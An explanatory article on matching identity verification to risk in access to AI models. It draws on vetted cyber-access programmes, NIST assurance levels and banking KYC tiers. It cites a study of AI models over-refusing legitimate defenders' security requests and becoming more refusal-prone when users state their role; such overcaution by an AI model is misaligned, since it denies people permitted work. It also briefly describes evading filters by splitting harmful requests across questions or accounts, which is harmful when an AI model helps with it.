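# Matching identity checks to risk in access to AI capabilities

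## Why access to an AI model might depend on who is asking

Companies that offer AI models over the internet increasingly match identity checks to risk, asking for stronger evidence of who users are and why they want access as the model or task becomes more dangerous. A user who wants help with a cover letter may need only an email address, while one who wants to try out a working attack on a computer system may have to photograph a passport, name an employer and describe the job. As recently as 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey of research questions, described schemes that require authorisation for risky capabilities as "currently hypothetical". By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both ran programmes that relax a model's restrictions for security professionals they have vetted.

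### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Most requests to an AI model are plainly harmless and some are plainly harmful, but others could be either, because people with different intentions can send the same words. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a publicly catalogued vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. A security team could use the exploit to check that a fix works after installing it, while an intruder could use the same code to attack servers that have not been patched.

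When asked to write an exploit from an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 either stopped with a warning about cybersecurity risk or declined and offered defensive aids such as a version scanner. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted as a defender, it wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and the documentation. When a follow-up prompt told it to run the attack against a live web address, GPT-5.5 refused the vetted user too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained to be more permissive and reserves for users who pass stronger verification, built the tool, which it then tested on a local service. OpenAI chose these outputs to illustrate the behaviour it intends, so they do not show how reliably the models follow it.

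Finding and testing software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both protective or scientific work and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" is ambiguous, because the code may belong to somebody else. In biology, Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) considers the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A model would refuse an open request for help with immune escape, but an attacker can break that request into ordinary-looking questions and ask them one at a time. Wybitul concludes that a filter that reads only the text will inevitably turn away some honest users and help some dishonest ones.

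Explaining a legitimate purpose may make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. Counting evasive or watered-down answers as refusals, the models refused 21.8% of the time when students mentioned their role, with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% when they did not. Harder tasks might have prompted more explanations, which could account for some of the difference. But when the researchers removed the explanations from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the explanations themselves seem to have caused much of the increase. One hypothesis in the paper is that models learn to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

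The models in that experiment (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) all date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The underlying problem remains, because anyone can type that they are on the blue team, and a model that acted on that claim would be less protected against misuse than one that ignored it. Context can settle the matter only if the user cannot make it up, which in practice means it has to come from outside the conversation.

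### What a provider can vary from one user to the next

A provider can bring in outside evidence because most people use a model that runs on the provider's computers, not a copy of their own. Users reach the model in one of three ways. They can sign in to a chat account, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Their software can send requests through an API (application programming interface), using a secret key that ties each request to a customer's account. Or they can go through a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which offers models from outside developers to its own customers. In each case the request comes from an account, but the provider may not know who the person behind it is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, distinguishes this kind of account identity from the full customer identification that regulators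 demand.

When requests come through accounts, a provider can treat accounts differently. The bluntest way is to restrict which models each account can use. For example, OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised cybersecurity model, even from organisations that already have its highest tier of cyber access.

A provider can also vary access more finely by changing which safeguards apply to each user, meaning the refusals, automatic filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do. Two people can then get different answers from the same model. Under OpenAI's access rules in late November 2026, approved users got fewer refusals on certain models, but only after an administrator had enabled the option and the user had switched it on for the request.

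Providers can also limit how much each customer uses a model. Ansari records that Anthropic's entry-level API customers could send 50 requests a minute and customers in its fourth tier 4,000. OpenAI sorted API customers into a free tier and five paid ones, which required payments of between $5 and $1,000. Such tiers can slow an abuser down, but they are based on spending, and someone with a stolen card can meet a spending threshold. OpenAI warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access to its cyber programme.

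How much a provider can see depends on how the user reaches the model. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may limit permissive models on third-party platforms, where it has less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. Even so, by November some of its restricted cyber access was available through Amazon Bedrock.

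Developers cannot enforce any of these settings once they release a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, stress that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor, slow or revoke the use of that copy. Identity checks therefore matter only for models to which the developer still controls access.

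### Four questions about one applicant

"Verifying a user" can mean at least four different things. An imaginary applicant, Karin Holt, looks after network security for a group of hospitals and wants a model to test whether the React flaw still works against the hospitals' appointment server.

A provider wants to know that each account belongs to a different real person, and not to a script or someone it has banned, though it may not need the person's name yet. Bans and volume limits work only on users who cannot return under a new name. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that automatic filters can miss an attack whose steps a user has spread over several accounts. Under the rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can use identity verification for only one account or organisation.

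Identity proofing checks whether a person who claims to be Karin Holt is Karin Holt. The US standards agency NIST grades it by strength. The usual evidence is a physical government document and a selfie that matches its photograph. If the check succeeds, the provider knows whom to hold responsible if the account is linked to an attack, but it has learned nothing about her intentions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the purpose of the data as confirming who the user is.

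To judge whether a user has a legitimate reason to test a hospital server, the provider needs to know whether she works for the hospital, whether it owns the server, and whether someone with the authority to do so has approved the test. A passport is not evidence of any of this, and a criminal with a genuine one can pass an identity check. Vetted programmes therefore check legitimacy too. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* tells applicants to describe their security work, and OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation and the defensive tasks it plans. Conversely, a researcher who has reported flaws responsibly for years under a pseudonym has good evidence of purpose but, without an identity document, none of legal identity.

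Authentication means checking at each sign-in that the user is the person who enrolled. Karin Holt, for example, may have enrolled honestly in March, then lost her password to a fake sign-in page in April or lent her login to a contractor. Authentication matters more after careful vetting, because the account is then worth more to a thief. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on phishing-resistant sign-in protection. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems had it. OpenAI also forbids approved users to share or sell their access, but sign-in protection alone cannot stop a user who is willing to break that rule.

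"Know your customer" (KYC) is a banking term that covers both identifying customers and understanding their business. People often use it to combine these two questions when discussing AI access, which encourages them to treat a successful document check as a finding that the user is trustworthy. OpenAI tells customers that verification is only "one part of access eligibility", and a verified account may still not have access to the model or feature its owner wanted.

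### The ladder, and how far up it to send people

The checks themselves form a rough ladder:

- Email: the user opens a message and confirms control of the address.
- Phone and payment: the user enters a code from a text message, or pays with a card.
- Identity document and face: the user photographs a government ID and takes a live selfie.
- Vetted programme: the user, often together with an employer, explains the work, and the provider decides whether to grant access.

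Real systems are less tidy than the list. OpenAI, for instance, asks advertisers to verify their business without verifying an individual's identity.

Under a principle of proportionality, users should have to prove no more and no less than the risk warrants. Toh and Jain apply this to AI, arguing that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for serious harm increase. They warn against giving everyone unconditional access to every gain in capability, and against restricting low-risk systems out of fear of the most advanced ones. Under their scheme, people could use small teaching models anonymously. Research and development would require registration and identification, with controls that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems. They want regulatory bodies to administer the scheme,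 whereas companies run the current programmes.

Proposals differ on what the provider should grade by risk. Toh and Jain mostly grade whole systems. OpenAI argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the evidence that the user can be trusted and the level of access. Wybitul grades subjects within a single model, so that basic biology would need no check, gene-editing protocols would need an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins would need a biosafety certificate. Grading by subject would spare the most people from checks, since a biologist could use nearly all of a powerful model without one. But it requires software that can recognise a sensitive subject as the model answers, and Wybitul concedes that nobody had tested the candidate methods for this purpose.

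Putting everybody through the strongest check would be simpler, but a record that links real names to requests exposes people to surveillance and leaks, and a certificate that only some countries issue shuts out qualified researchers elsewhere. Even the document check excludes some people, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts a digital driving licence. These problems matter more than the fee, at least for documents, since Wybitul puts a commercial identity check at under $2 per user, paid once. The strongest check would also bring very little benefit for most requests. Wybitul estimated, from data on the use of Anthropic's models, that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

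Users also object to identity checks. In June 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that the company would ask some people for a passport or driving licence and a selfie, and that the data-retention policies of Persona, which carries out the checks, had already drawn criticism. An Anthropic spokesperson said the change concerned a small subset of users with flagged accounts, who could use the check to appeal. Anthropic's help page lists more occasions for checks, including access to certain capabilities. OpenAI softens its requirement differently, by letting customers who fail verification keep the access they already had.

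Providers could instead refuse risky requests from everyone, and for some requests they roughly do. Anthropic blocks activities such as ransomware development, which have little or no defensive use, and does not let users lift the block through its ordinary application process. It treats exploiting vulnerabilities differently, as high-risk work that defenders also do. Refusing that work to everyone would most hurt the defenders it is supposed to protect. In the competition data of Campbell and colleagues, the 2024 models refused 12.2% of defenders' requests overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening systems against attack. A real attacker could have chosen a model without such restrictions. Removing the knowledge during training would also harm legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum judges that removing all dual-use content would severely degrade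 a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security.

Wybitul argues for the middle course. If a provider demands verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, no honest user is worse off, because the worst outcome is the refusal they would have met anyway, and some gain access. That part seems right, but the claim that safety need not suffer is weaker. It depends on checks strict enough to deter nearly all attackers, and any attacker who gets through receives help that a blanket refusal would have denied. The argument also doesn't cover requests that models currently answer for everyone. Requiring verification for those may stop some attacks, but honest users would lose the unverified access they have now.

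## How NIST grades confidence in an identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a scale for how firmly an organisation has established who its online users are, and a procedure for deciding which level a particular service needs. Federal agencies have to follow both, and NIST suggests that private companies may consider them where appropriate. The scale is useful for AI access because it gives a fixed meaning to loose phrases such as "strong identity check". The procedure carries over less well because it is meant to keep out people who pretend to be someone else, while an AI company also has to worry about misuse by people who give their real identity.

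### From one scale to three

The scale goes back to December 2003, when the White House budget office told federal agencies to sort their online transactions into four assurance levels, from little or no confidence in a user's identity to very high confidence. NIST then published technical requirements for each level in SP 800-63. Each level combined two measures: how carefully an agency had identified someone, and how hard it would be for a thief to sign in as that person. But a service may want one without the other. A whistleblower hotline, for example, has good reason to protect its users' accounts but no reason to learn their names.

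In 2017 NIST replaced the single number with three grades, each running from 1 to 3. The identity assurance level (IAL) grades proofing, and the authentication assurance level (AAL) grades sign-in. The federation assurance level (FAL) grades the messages one organisation uses to vouch for a user to another. The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) mentions that the split supports pseudonymous users with strong sign-in protection.

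The fourth revision also changed the meaning of IAL1. In 2017 the label covered accounts without identity proofing. It now requires a light identity check, and accounts without proofing have no IAL. Older documents that call an email-only account "IAL1" use the earlier meaning.

The European Union also has three levels, called low, substantial and high. Under its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, a low-level scheme should reduce the risk that someone misuses an identity, a substantial one should reduce it substantially, and a high one should prevent misuse. These levels correspond only loosely to IAL1, IAL2 and IAL3, because an EU level covers a whole scheme, such as a national identity card with its app, from enrolment to sign-in. A scheme with careful proofing but weak sign-in would get a high IAL and a low AAL in the American system, while in the EU the weak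 sign-in would lower its single level. A public service that requires the substantial or high level must legally accept other member states' officially notified schemes of at least that level. Member states also have to provide a digital identity wallet, a phone app, at the high level. In the United States, the proofing volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A; Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) places the wallet's identity data in its strongest class of evidence.

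### What an applicant has to show

Proofing has three steps. Suppose the applicant is again Karin Holt, who looks after the hospitals' network security. In resolution, the provider collects enough details to distinguish her from every other Karin Holt. In validation, it checks that her documents are genuine and her details accurate, for instance against the records of the office that issued her driving licence. In verification, it checks that the documents belong to the person applying. At every level, Temoshok and colleagues require the details to include a government number, such as a passport or driving licence number. They forbid verification by personal questions, such as the name of a first school, because an attacker may have found or bought the answers.

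Documents and accounts count as fair, strong or superior evidence, depending on how carefully the issuer identified the holder and how well others can check the evidence. A mobile phone account, a bank account or an employee card is fair. A physical driving licence is strong because it carries a photograph and a public authority issued it under written procedures with outside oversight. Superior evidence must also contain data that the issuer has digitally signed, so that software can detect any alteration. The holder must have enrolled with staff present. Passports with a chip and digital driving licences are superior.

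| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks it targets | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal details | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and simple trickery | Also advanced forgery, theft and trickery, and users who later deny their actions |
| Evidence | One item of any class | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Same as IAL2 |
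| Setting | Online or on site, with or without staff | Same as IAL1 | On site, with staff |
| Tie to the applicant | A code, a small payment, an account sign-in or a face comparison | Similar methods, with stricter rules for stronger documents | A face or other biometric comparison, and a biometric sample that the provider keeps |

NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* presents IAL1 as a compromise between catching fraud and turning away honest users, and makes automated face matching optional. Karin Holt could use her mobile phone account as evidence. The provider would confirm with the phone company that the account is hers, check her government number and other details against reliable records, and text her a code to enter. A thief with her phone and details could pass, but someone enrolling ten thousand invented people would need matching records for each one.

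At IAL2 she needs a second item unless the first is superior, and if she applies online she has to show that every item is hers. NIST allows three ways to show this and recommends that providers offer more than one. Software can compare her live face with the portrait on her document. If she would rather avoid automated matching, a trained employee can make the comparison, or the provider can post a code to an address it has confirmed with an authoritative source. She can also use digital evidence, for example by unlocking an identity wallet on her phone. A posted code slows down large-scale attackers because they have to wait for the post, but a relative who opens her mail could still defeat it.

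Under these rules, the usual check for AI accounts, a photographed document and a selfie, does not by itself provide enough evidence for IAL2. A passport counts as superior evidence only if the provider verifies the digital signature on its chip. A photograph of the same passport is strong evidence at best, and one strong item is enough for IAL1 but not for IAL2. Adding a phone account that the provider has properly validated could meet the IAL2 evidence rule. Companies may also run checks that applicants never see, so applicants can't tell which level a company reaches from the visible steps alone. The digital driving licences that OpenAI and Anthropic turn away would be better evidence than the plastic cards they accept, if read with the right equipment.

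IAL3 requires the same documents as IAL2 but a different setting. Karin Holt would have to appear at a place the provider controls, before a trained agent who sits with her or watches by video through a kiosk. The agent looks for materials such as putty or glue that could fake a fingerprint or face, and for signs that someone is coercing her. The provider keeps a biometric sample, partly so that she cannot later deny having taken part. While the agent is present, the provider also gives her a means of signing in or registers one she has brought, so that it is harder for someone else to intercept. NIST's detailed rules require matching her only to her strongest document, although its summary table requires matching her to all of them.

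### Signing in, and vouching for a user

AAL1 accepts a password alone. AAL2 requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code-generating device. The service must also offer an option that resists phishing, in which a fake sign-in page captures what the user types. AAL3 requires phishing resistance. The user must hold a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device, and must also enter a password or unlock the key with something like a PIN or fingerprint.

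Federation lets users sign in to many services without enrolling separately in each. When hospital staff open outside software through the hospital's login page, the hospital sends the software a message, called an assertion, confirming who has signed in. FAL1 protects against forged assertions. FAL2 also protects against attackers inserting an assertion into the wrong sign-in, and FAL3 also protects against a break-in at the organisation that issues the assertions. An AI company that relies on a customer's login page also relies on whatever identity checks the customer made when it hired its staff, and a higher FAL does not improve those checks.

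The three grades are independent of one another. A researcher who reports software flaws under a pseudonym can sign in at AAL3 with no IAL, and Temoshok and colleagues allow providers to open such accounts. The provider then has good evidence that the same person returns each time, without knowing who that person is.

### Five steps to a level

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* sets out how an organisation should choose among the levels. The organisation first describes what the service does, which groups use it, and what each group can do there. An online tax service, for instance, might have citizens who look at their own returns, tax preparers who file for clients, and administrators who decide what everyone else can do. The organisation must also list everyone a failure could hurt, including people who don't use the service. If an intruder got into a power plant's control system,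 for example, most of the victims would be people who live nearby.

In the second step, the organisation rates the harm an intruder could do as a member of each user group. It has to consider at least five kinds:

- disruption of the organisation's work
- damage to trust or reputation
- unauthorised access to information
- financial loss
- danger to life, health or the environment

The organisation rates each kind of harm to each affected party as Low if the effect would be limited, Moderate if serious and High if severe or catastrophic. For human safety, an injury that needs minor medical attention is Low and a death is High. The organisation then combines these into one rating for each group. It may take the highest, calculate a weighted average or use another method, as long as it uses the same method for all its services.

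The third step turns the combined rating into initial levels. The organisation first decides whether it needs proofing, which it can skip if the service needs no personal information for its transactions or if accepting unverified details would do insignificant harm. Otherwise, a Low rating leads to IAL1 and AAL1, Moderate to IAL2 and AAL2, and High to IAL3 and AAL3. For federation, High leads to FAL2 or FAL3, depending on a further assessment. The IAL and AAL can differ. For example, a low-impact service that lets people see personal information may still need AAL2, because a 2014 executive order requires federal agencies to use more than one kind of proof in such cases.

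The steps so far cover only the harm that an identity check might prevent. NIST treats the harm that a check can cause as a second dimension of risk and addresses it in the fourth step, called tailoring. An honest applicant may lack the right document, fail a face comparison, or give up. A thief may steal the passport scans and face images the provider has stored. Stricter proofing can make both problems worse. IAL3 requires a visit and a stored biometric sample, so a provider that chooses it out of caution shifts some of the risk to its applicants.

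The organisation must therefore assess the effects on privacy, the barriers to honest users, and how well the checks suit the attackers it faces before it settles on a level. NIST does not say how much weight each should get. The organisation can then raise or lower the level, replace a requirement with a comparable one (a compensating control), or add a further safeguard (a supplemental control). It may also change nothing, but it must still do the assessment and record its reasons. Temoshok and colleagues also provide for applicants who do not fit the standard process. A trusted referee, a specially trained member of staff, can decide the case of someone whose documents show a former name. An applicant reference can vouch for someone who is homeless.

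As the last step, NIST recommends continuously tracking how many people pass, fail or abandon the process. It also recommends adjusting the failure rate for suspected fraud to estimate how many honest people the check has rejected. Comparing these figures by region, age or sex can show whether the failures fall on one group. Users must have a way to complain, and human staff must be able to overrule an automated decision. An AI company that published such figures would let outsiders judge how its checks affect honest users.

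### An AI service with four groups of users

This example applies the procedure to an invented AI company. The ratings and levels below are illustrative and do not come from NIST or any real company. For each group, the company uses the highest rating in any category as the combined rating.

| User group | Combined impact | Initial levels | Possible change after tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Low | No proofing, AAL2 | AAL1 for a version that stores no conversations |
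| Ordinary API use | Low | IAL1, AAL2 | No proofing below a small monthly volume |
| Looser cyber safeguards | Moderate | IAL2, AAL2 | Phishing-resistant sign-in only |
| Testing of critical infrastructure | High | IAL3, AAL3 | Video proofing if the employer has checked identity in person |

**General chat.** The company requires no identity proofing, because it doesn't need a real name to help with a cover letter and someone who signs up under a false one gains little. A stolen account is more serious, because the thief could read months of conversations about the owner's health or work. The company therefore raises sign-in to AAL2 to protect this personal information, although the combined impact is Low. For users without a second device, it could offer a chat that stores nothing and requires only a password. NIST suggests dividing services this way so that people can reach less sensitive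 functions with less assurance.

In ordinary API use, an impostor could open accounts with stolen names and cards, and a thief could run up a customer's bill. Spending limits keep each loss small, but an attacker can do this thousands of times, and IAL1 targets that kind of attack. AAL2 protects the web page where customers create their API keys, but not the keys themselves, which software uses with nobody present. NIST's guidelines do not explicitly address such machine-to-machine access. The company could waive identity proofing for small volumes, to spare students and hobbyists, and record the volume limit as a compensating control.

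**Looser cyber safeguards.** An impostor posing as Karin Holt would get a model that writes working exploits. Most of the victims would be people who don't use the service, such as the owners of unpatched servers, but the procedure counts them too. The company expects serious financial loss, stolen information and disruption, but nothing catastrophic, so it rates the potential harm Moderate. Because these accounts would attract thieves, the company also rules out any sign-in method that a fake page could defeat. NIST gives this as an example of a supplemental control.

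The Moderate rating is debatable. An attack on a hospital can endanger patients, and a company that based its rating on that case would choose High for the group and require every security researcher to attend an on-site appointment. Even IAL2 excludes researchers who will not give their legal names, however good their record.

**Testing of critical infrastructure.** Engineers in this group use the model to probe the controls of facilities such as waterworks, and an impostor could use the same help to disrupt a town's water supply. Suppose the company scores the five kinds of harm from 1 (Low) to 3 (High), with 3 for danger to life, 3 for disruption of work, and 2 for each of the others. The average is 2.4, which rounds to Moderate and would lead to IAL2. The company's rule, which uses the highest score, leads to IAL3. That rule seems better here because an average lets the lower scores for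 milder harms offset the high score for danger to life.

IAL3 creates another problem, because an engineer may live a day's travel from the nearest proofing site. The company could instead accept a live video session if the waterworks had already checked the engineer's identity in person. NIST permits such substitutions provided the organisation records its reasons and the remaining risk. That risk would be considerable, because a careless or dishonest employer could let an impostor through. If the engineers signed in through the waterworks' own login page, the company would also need at least FAL2.

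### An attacker who enrols under his own name

All four assessments started from an intruder, someone using an account without authorization. Now suppose a man called Daniel Moss applies for looser cyber safeguards because he wants to break into companies. He uses his own passport, face and address. Resolution would match him to one person, validation would confirm that his documents are genuine, and verification would confirm that they are his. An agent at IAL3 would see no mask or forgery. NIST's procedure would have worked correctly, and Moss would get access to a model that can write exploits.

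Temoshok and colleagues sort the threats to proofing into four categories: impersonation, false identities or false claims about an identity, the deception or coercion of applicants, and attacks on the provider's own systems. A truthful applicant with bad intentions fits none of them. Moss would come closer to fitting one if he lied about his job, and a provider could add employment to the details it validates. That check might confirm that he works for a security firm, but it would not show what he plans to do with the model. The provider also could not use an IAL to grade the firm, because the guidelines apply only to natural persons. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may use proofing as part of deciding who is suitable for a service, but they leave those decisions outside the volume's scope.

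This gap matters less for a tax account. People who sign in to their own accounts mostly see their own returns, so the main danger is impostors, and keeping them out removes much of the risk. With a model that writes exploits, the damage does not depend on whether the name on the account is true. The company in the example rated the harm as Moderate and responded with stricter proofing, but proofing can reduce only the harm that comes from false identities. If six of ten malicious applicants used false identities and four used their own, a check that caught 90% of the false ones would let through 4.6 attackers on average, and a perfect check would let through four. Moving Moss from IAL2 to IAL3 would add only a visit and a stored biometric sample.

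Proofing can still deter him. Temoshok and colleagues give accountability as one reason to identify users, using the example of someone who changes the rate at which a dam releases water. A person who has shown a passport knows that the police could find them, and some would-be attackers will give up for that reason. The deterrent is weakest for people the police can't reach, such as those whose own government protects them, and for anyone who doesn't expect to be traced or doesn't care.

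If Moss goes ahead, a proofed account gives investigators a name to start from. They still need evidence that links the attack to the account, and the account to him at the time. The second link depends on the AAL. If only a password protected the account, he can say that somebody stole the password, and a careful identity check six months earlier will not disprove this. This is a reason to raise sign-in protection along with proofing, even though NIST lets the two differ.

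The provider can also ban Moss afterwards, and a ban tied to his passport number is harder to escape than one tied to an email address. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to suspend or close the accounts of people who break the rules. If a provider allows several accounts per person, it must track which ones share a government number or other core details. A ban is most useful against abuse that takes many sessions, such as a string of break-ins, and does little against an attack that needs the model only once. Moss could still go to another company or persuade a friend to enrol.

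The ban also conflicts with privacy. After closing an account, the provider must delete the personal information in it according to its published or contractual retention rules, but it needs to keep some record of the user to recognise him if he applies again. How long a ban lasts in practice therefore depends partly on the deletion schedule. Deleting everything promptly would protect former users from leaks, but it would also let Moss apply again with the same passport.

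## How banks match customer checks to risk

Banks have long faced customers like Daniel Moss, because a money launderer can hold a genuine passport. So besides identity, they check who really owns the money, what the account is for, and whether later payments fit that purpose. They also check more when the risk is higher, so someone opening a basic savings account answers fewer questions than someone who wants to move millions between countries.

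The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for these checks. *The FATF Recommendations* (FATF, 2012), last amended in June 2026, sets out 40 standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Countries put these standards into their own law and can adapt the measures to local circumstances. FATF and its regional partners assess how well each country has implemented them.

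### What a bank has to find out

CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, which reproduces the central rule for FATF's Caribbean members, bars anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. A bank must carry out customer due diligence when it takes on a customer, when someone makes a one-off transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, when it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, and when it doubts the identification data it already holds. In AI access, the nearest equivalent to the last two cases is a step-up check, an additional check on an existing user who asks for something riskier or behaves unusually.

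Due diligence has four parts. When a furniture importer applies for an account, for example, the bank first identifies the company and the person applying on its behalf, and verifies both against independent sources such as a company register and a passport. Second, it looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, because the director who signs the forms may be working for someone else. Third, it asks what the account is for, and the company says it will pay factories in Vietnam and receive money from shops. Fourth, it monitors the account for activity that doesn't fit that description, such as a large payment from an online casino, which it would have to look into.

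If the bank cannot complete the first three parts, it should not open the account and should consider reporting the applicant. Whenever it suspects that money comes from crime, it must tell the national financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects such reports, without alerting the customer. Only the first part of due diligence resembles NIST's identity proofing, while the other parts deal with what a truthful applicant might do next.

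### Lighter and heavier checks

Recommendation 1 establishes the risk-based approach, under which countries and banks work out where money laundering is likely and put more effort there and less elsewhere. CGAP's *Seizing the Moment*, a commentary from a partnership that works on poor people's access to finance, dates the obligation to 2012. FATF introduced it partly because its earlier, uniform rules had shut people out of banking. FATF's notes to Recommendation 10 give examples of how the checks can differ:

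| | Simplified | Standard | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The bank may verify it after opening the account, for instance once transactions pass a threshold | The bank verifies it before or while taking on the customer | The bank also asks for details such as occupation and assets |
| Purpose | The bank may infer it from the type of account | The bank finds out what the account is for | The bank also asks where the money came from and why the customer is making particular payments |
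| Monitoring | Lighter, with fewer updates to the customer's details | Continuing | Closer, with more payments picked out for examination |
| Approval | Ordinary staff | Ordinary staff | Senior management |

A bank may not use simplified due diligence if it suspects a crime, however small the account. Banks apply enhanced due diligence to a foreign government minister even if the minister's documents are in order, because the office brings opportunities to take bribes. Enhanced due diligence mostly involves finding out more about the person's money, while NIST's higher levels only make an organisation surer of who someone is.

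Checks can also be heavier than the risk warrants. In May 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, told financial institutions to stop taking excessive steps to establish how customers became wealthy. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes circular on risk-proportionate source of wealth establishment* (2026), some of those steps went beyond both MAS's requirements and international standards. MAS wanted banks to focus on the larger or riskier sources of a customer's wealth. At the same time, Singapore's private banks promised to open accounts faster.

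### From permitting simpler checks to encouraging them

Between 2012 and 2025, FATF let countries allow simplified checks but didn't require them to. Many banks will demand full documents from everyone even if the rules permit less, because a bank may pay a large fine for accepting a money launderer but loses only a small account if it turns away an honest street trader.

In February 2025 FATF changed Recommendation 1 to require countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where the risk is lower. Banks must now consider varying their measures with the type and level of risk. Supervisors must take into account what a bank has already done to reduce a risk, because a partial view of the risk could push the bank into overcompliance. FATF also replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the standards. It defines a proportionate measure as one that appropriately corresponds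 to the identified risk and effectively mitigates it, so a simple check that does nothing about the risk would not qualify.

FATF also changed how it classifies remote dealings, in which the bank never meets the customer. It used to list them among its examples of potentially higher risk, and now does so only if the bank has not taken suitable precautions. Its reasons were that remote banking had become normal in many countries and that digital identity systems may have made it safer. FATF undertook the whole revision because many people, about 1.4 billion by its estimate, had no bank account.

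CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* explains that FATF previously defined financial inclusion as access to services, but its June 2025 guidance also counts active use. If two measures would both deal with a risk effectively, the guidance recommends that authorities and banks normally choose the less burdensome one. It also treats exclusion as a danger in itself, because people without accounts use unregulated channels. In Sweden, for example, asylum seekers often have no papers a bank will accept, so the bankers' association and the migration agency set up an online process through which the agency confirms an applicant's identity to the bank.

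Banks might not reduce their checks even when the rules allow it. FATF allows lighter identification for cross-border payments under 1,000 dollars or euros, but CGAP reports that large banks do not use the exemption because differing national rules make it impractical.

### Nigeria's three tiers

Many countries apply the risk-based approach through tiered accounts. A customer who can prove little about their identity gets a limited account and can get fewer restrictions by providing more proof. Nigeria introduced three tiers in January 2013, when about 64% of adults, or 56.3 million people, had no access to financial services. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Introduction of Three-Tiered Know Your Customer (KYC) Requirements* (2013) attributed this partly to many people lacking identity documents and being unable to afford them. The central bank argued that demanding full documents from everyone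 also undermined the fight against money laundering, because it kept people in the informal economy.

The Central Bank of Nigeria raised the deposit and balance caps in its *Review of Restrictions and Limits on Levels I and II* (2016) and tightened the identity requirements in 2023. The table combines the three sets of rules. BVN is the Bank Verification Number, which banks issue after recording a customer's biometrics, and NIN is the National Identification Number.

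| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check in 2013 | Photograph and basic details, with no verification | The same details, verified against official databases | Full documents, in person at a branch |
| Number required since December 2023 | BVN or NIN | BVN and NIN | BVN and NIN |
| Largest single deposit | ₦20,000 in 2013, ₦50,000 from 2016 | ₦50,000, then ₦100,000 | No cap |
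| Largest balance | ₦200,000 in 2013, ₦300,000 from 2016 | ₦400,000, then ₦500,000 | No cap |
| Phone payments in 2013 | ₦3,000 each, ₦30,000 a day | ₦10,000 each, ₦100,000 a day | ₦100,000 each, ₦1 million a day |

In 2013, a market trader with no identity document could open a Tier 1 savings account by giving an agent her photograph, name, date and place of birth, address and phone number, without proving any of it. Anyone could pay money in, but only she could take it out, and she could not send it abroad. She could move up to Tier 2 once the bank had matched her details to an official record such as the voters' register. If a bank had not finished cross-checking a Tier 2 customer's identity when the account opened, it had to refuse withdrawals. The central bank also told banks to monitor every account continuously, however small, and to use that monitoring to decide when a customer had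 to provide more information.

The caps depended on each customer having only a few accounts. Under the 2013 limits, someone moving ₦10 million by phone through a single Tier 1 account would have needed 334 days. With fifty accounts it would have taken a week, and a bank that did not verify names had little chance of noticing that all fifty belonged to the same person.

The 2023 rules make such multiplication harder. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on Tier 1 Wallets and Accounts* (2023) stopped banks from opening Tier 1 accounts without a BVN or NIN. Banks must retrieve the customer's details electronically from the BVN or NIN database and stop the application if they differ from what the customer supplied. They must also record each new account in a shared industry database within 24 hours. From March 2024 they had to freeze existing Tier 1 accounts that had money in them but no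 number. As a result, Amina can no longer open an account on her word alone. She first has to enrol for a number, perhaps at a centre some distance away, even though the lowest tier was originally meant for people who found that kind of procedure too difficult or expensive.

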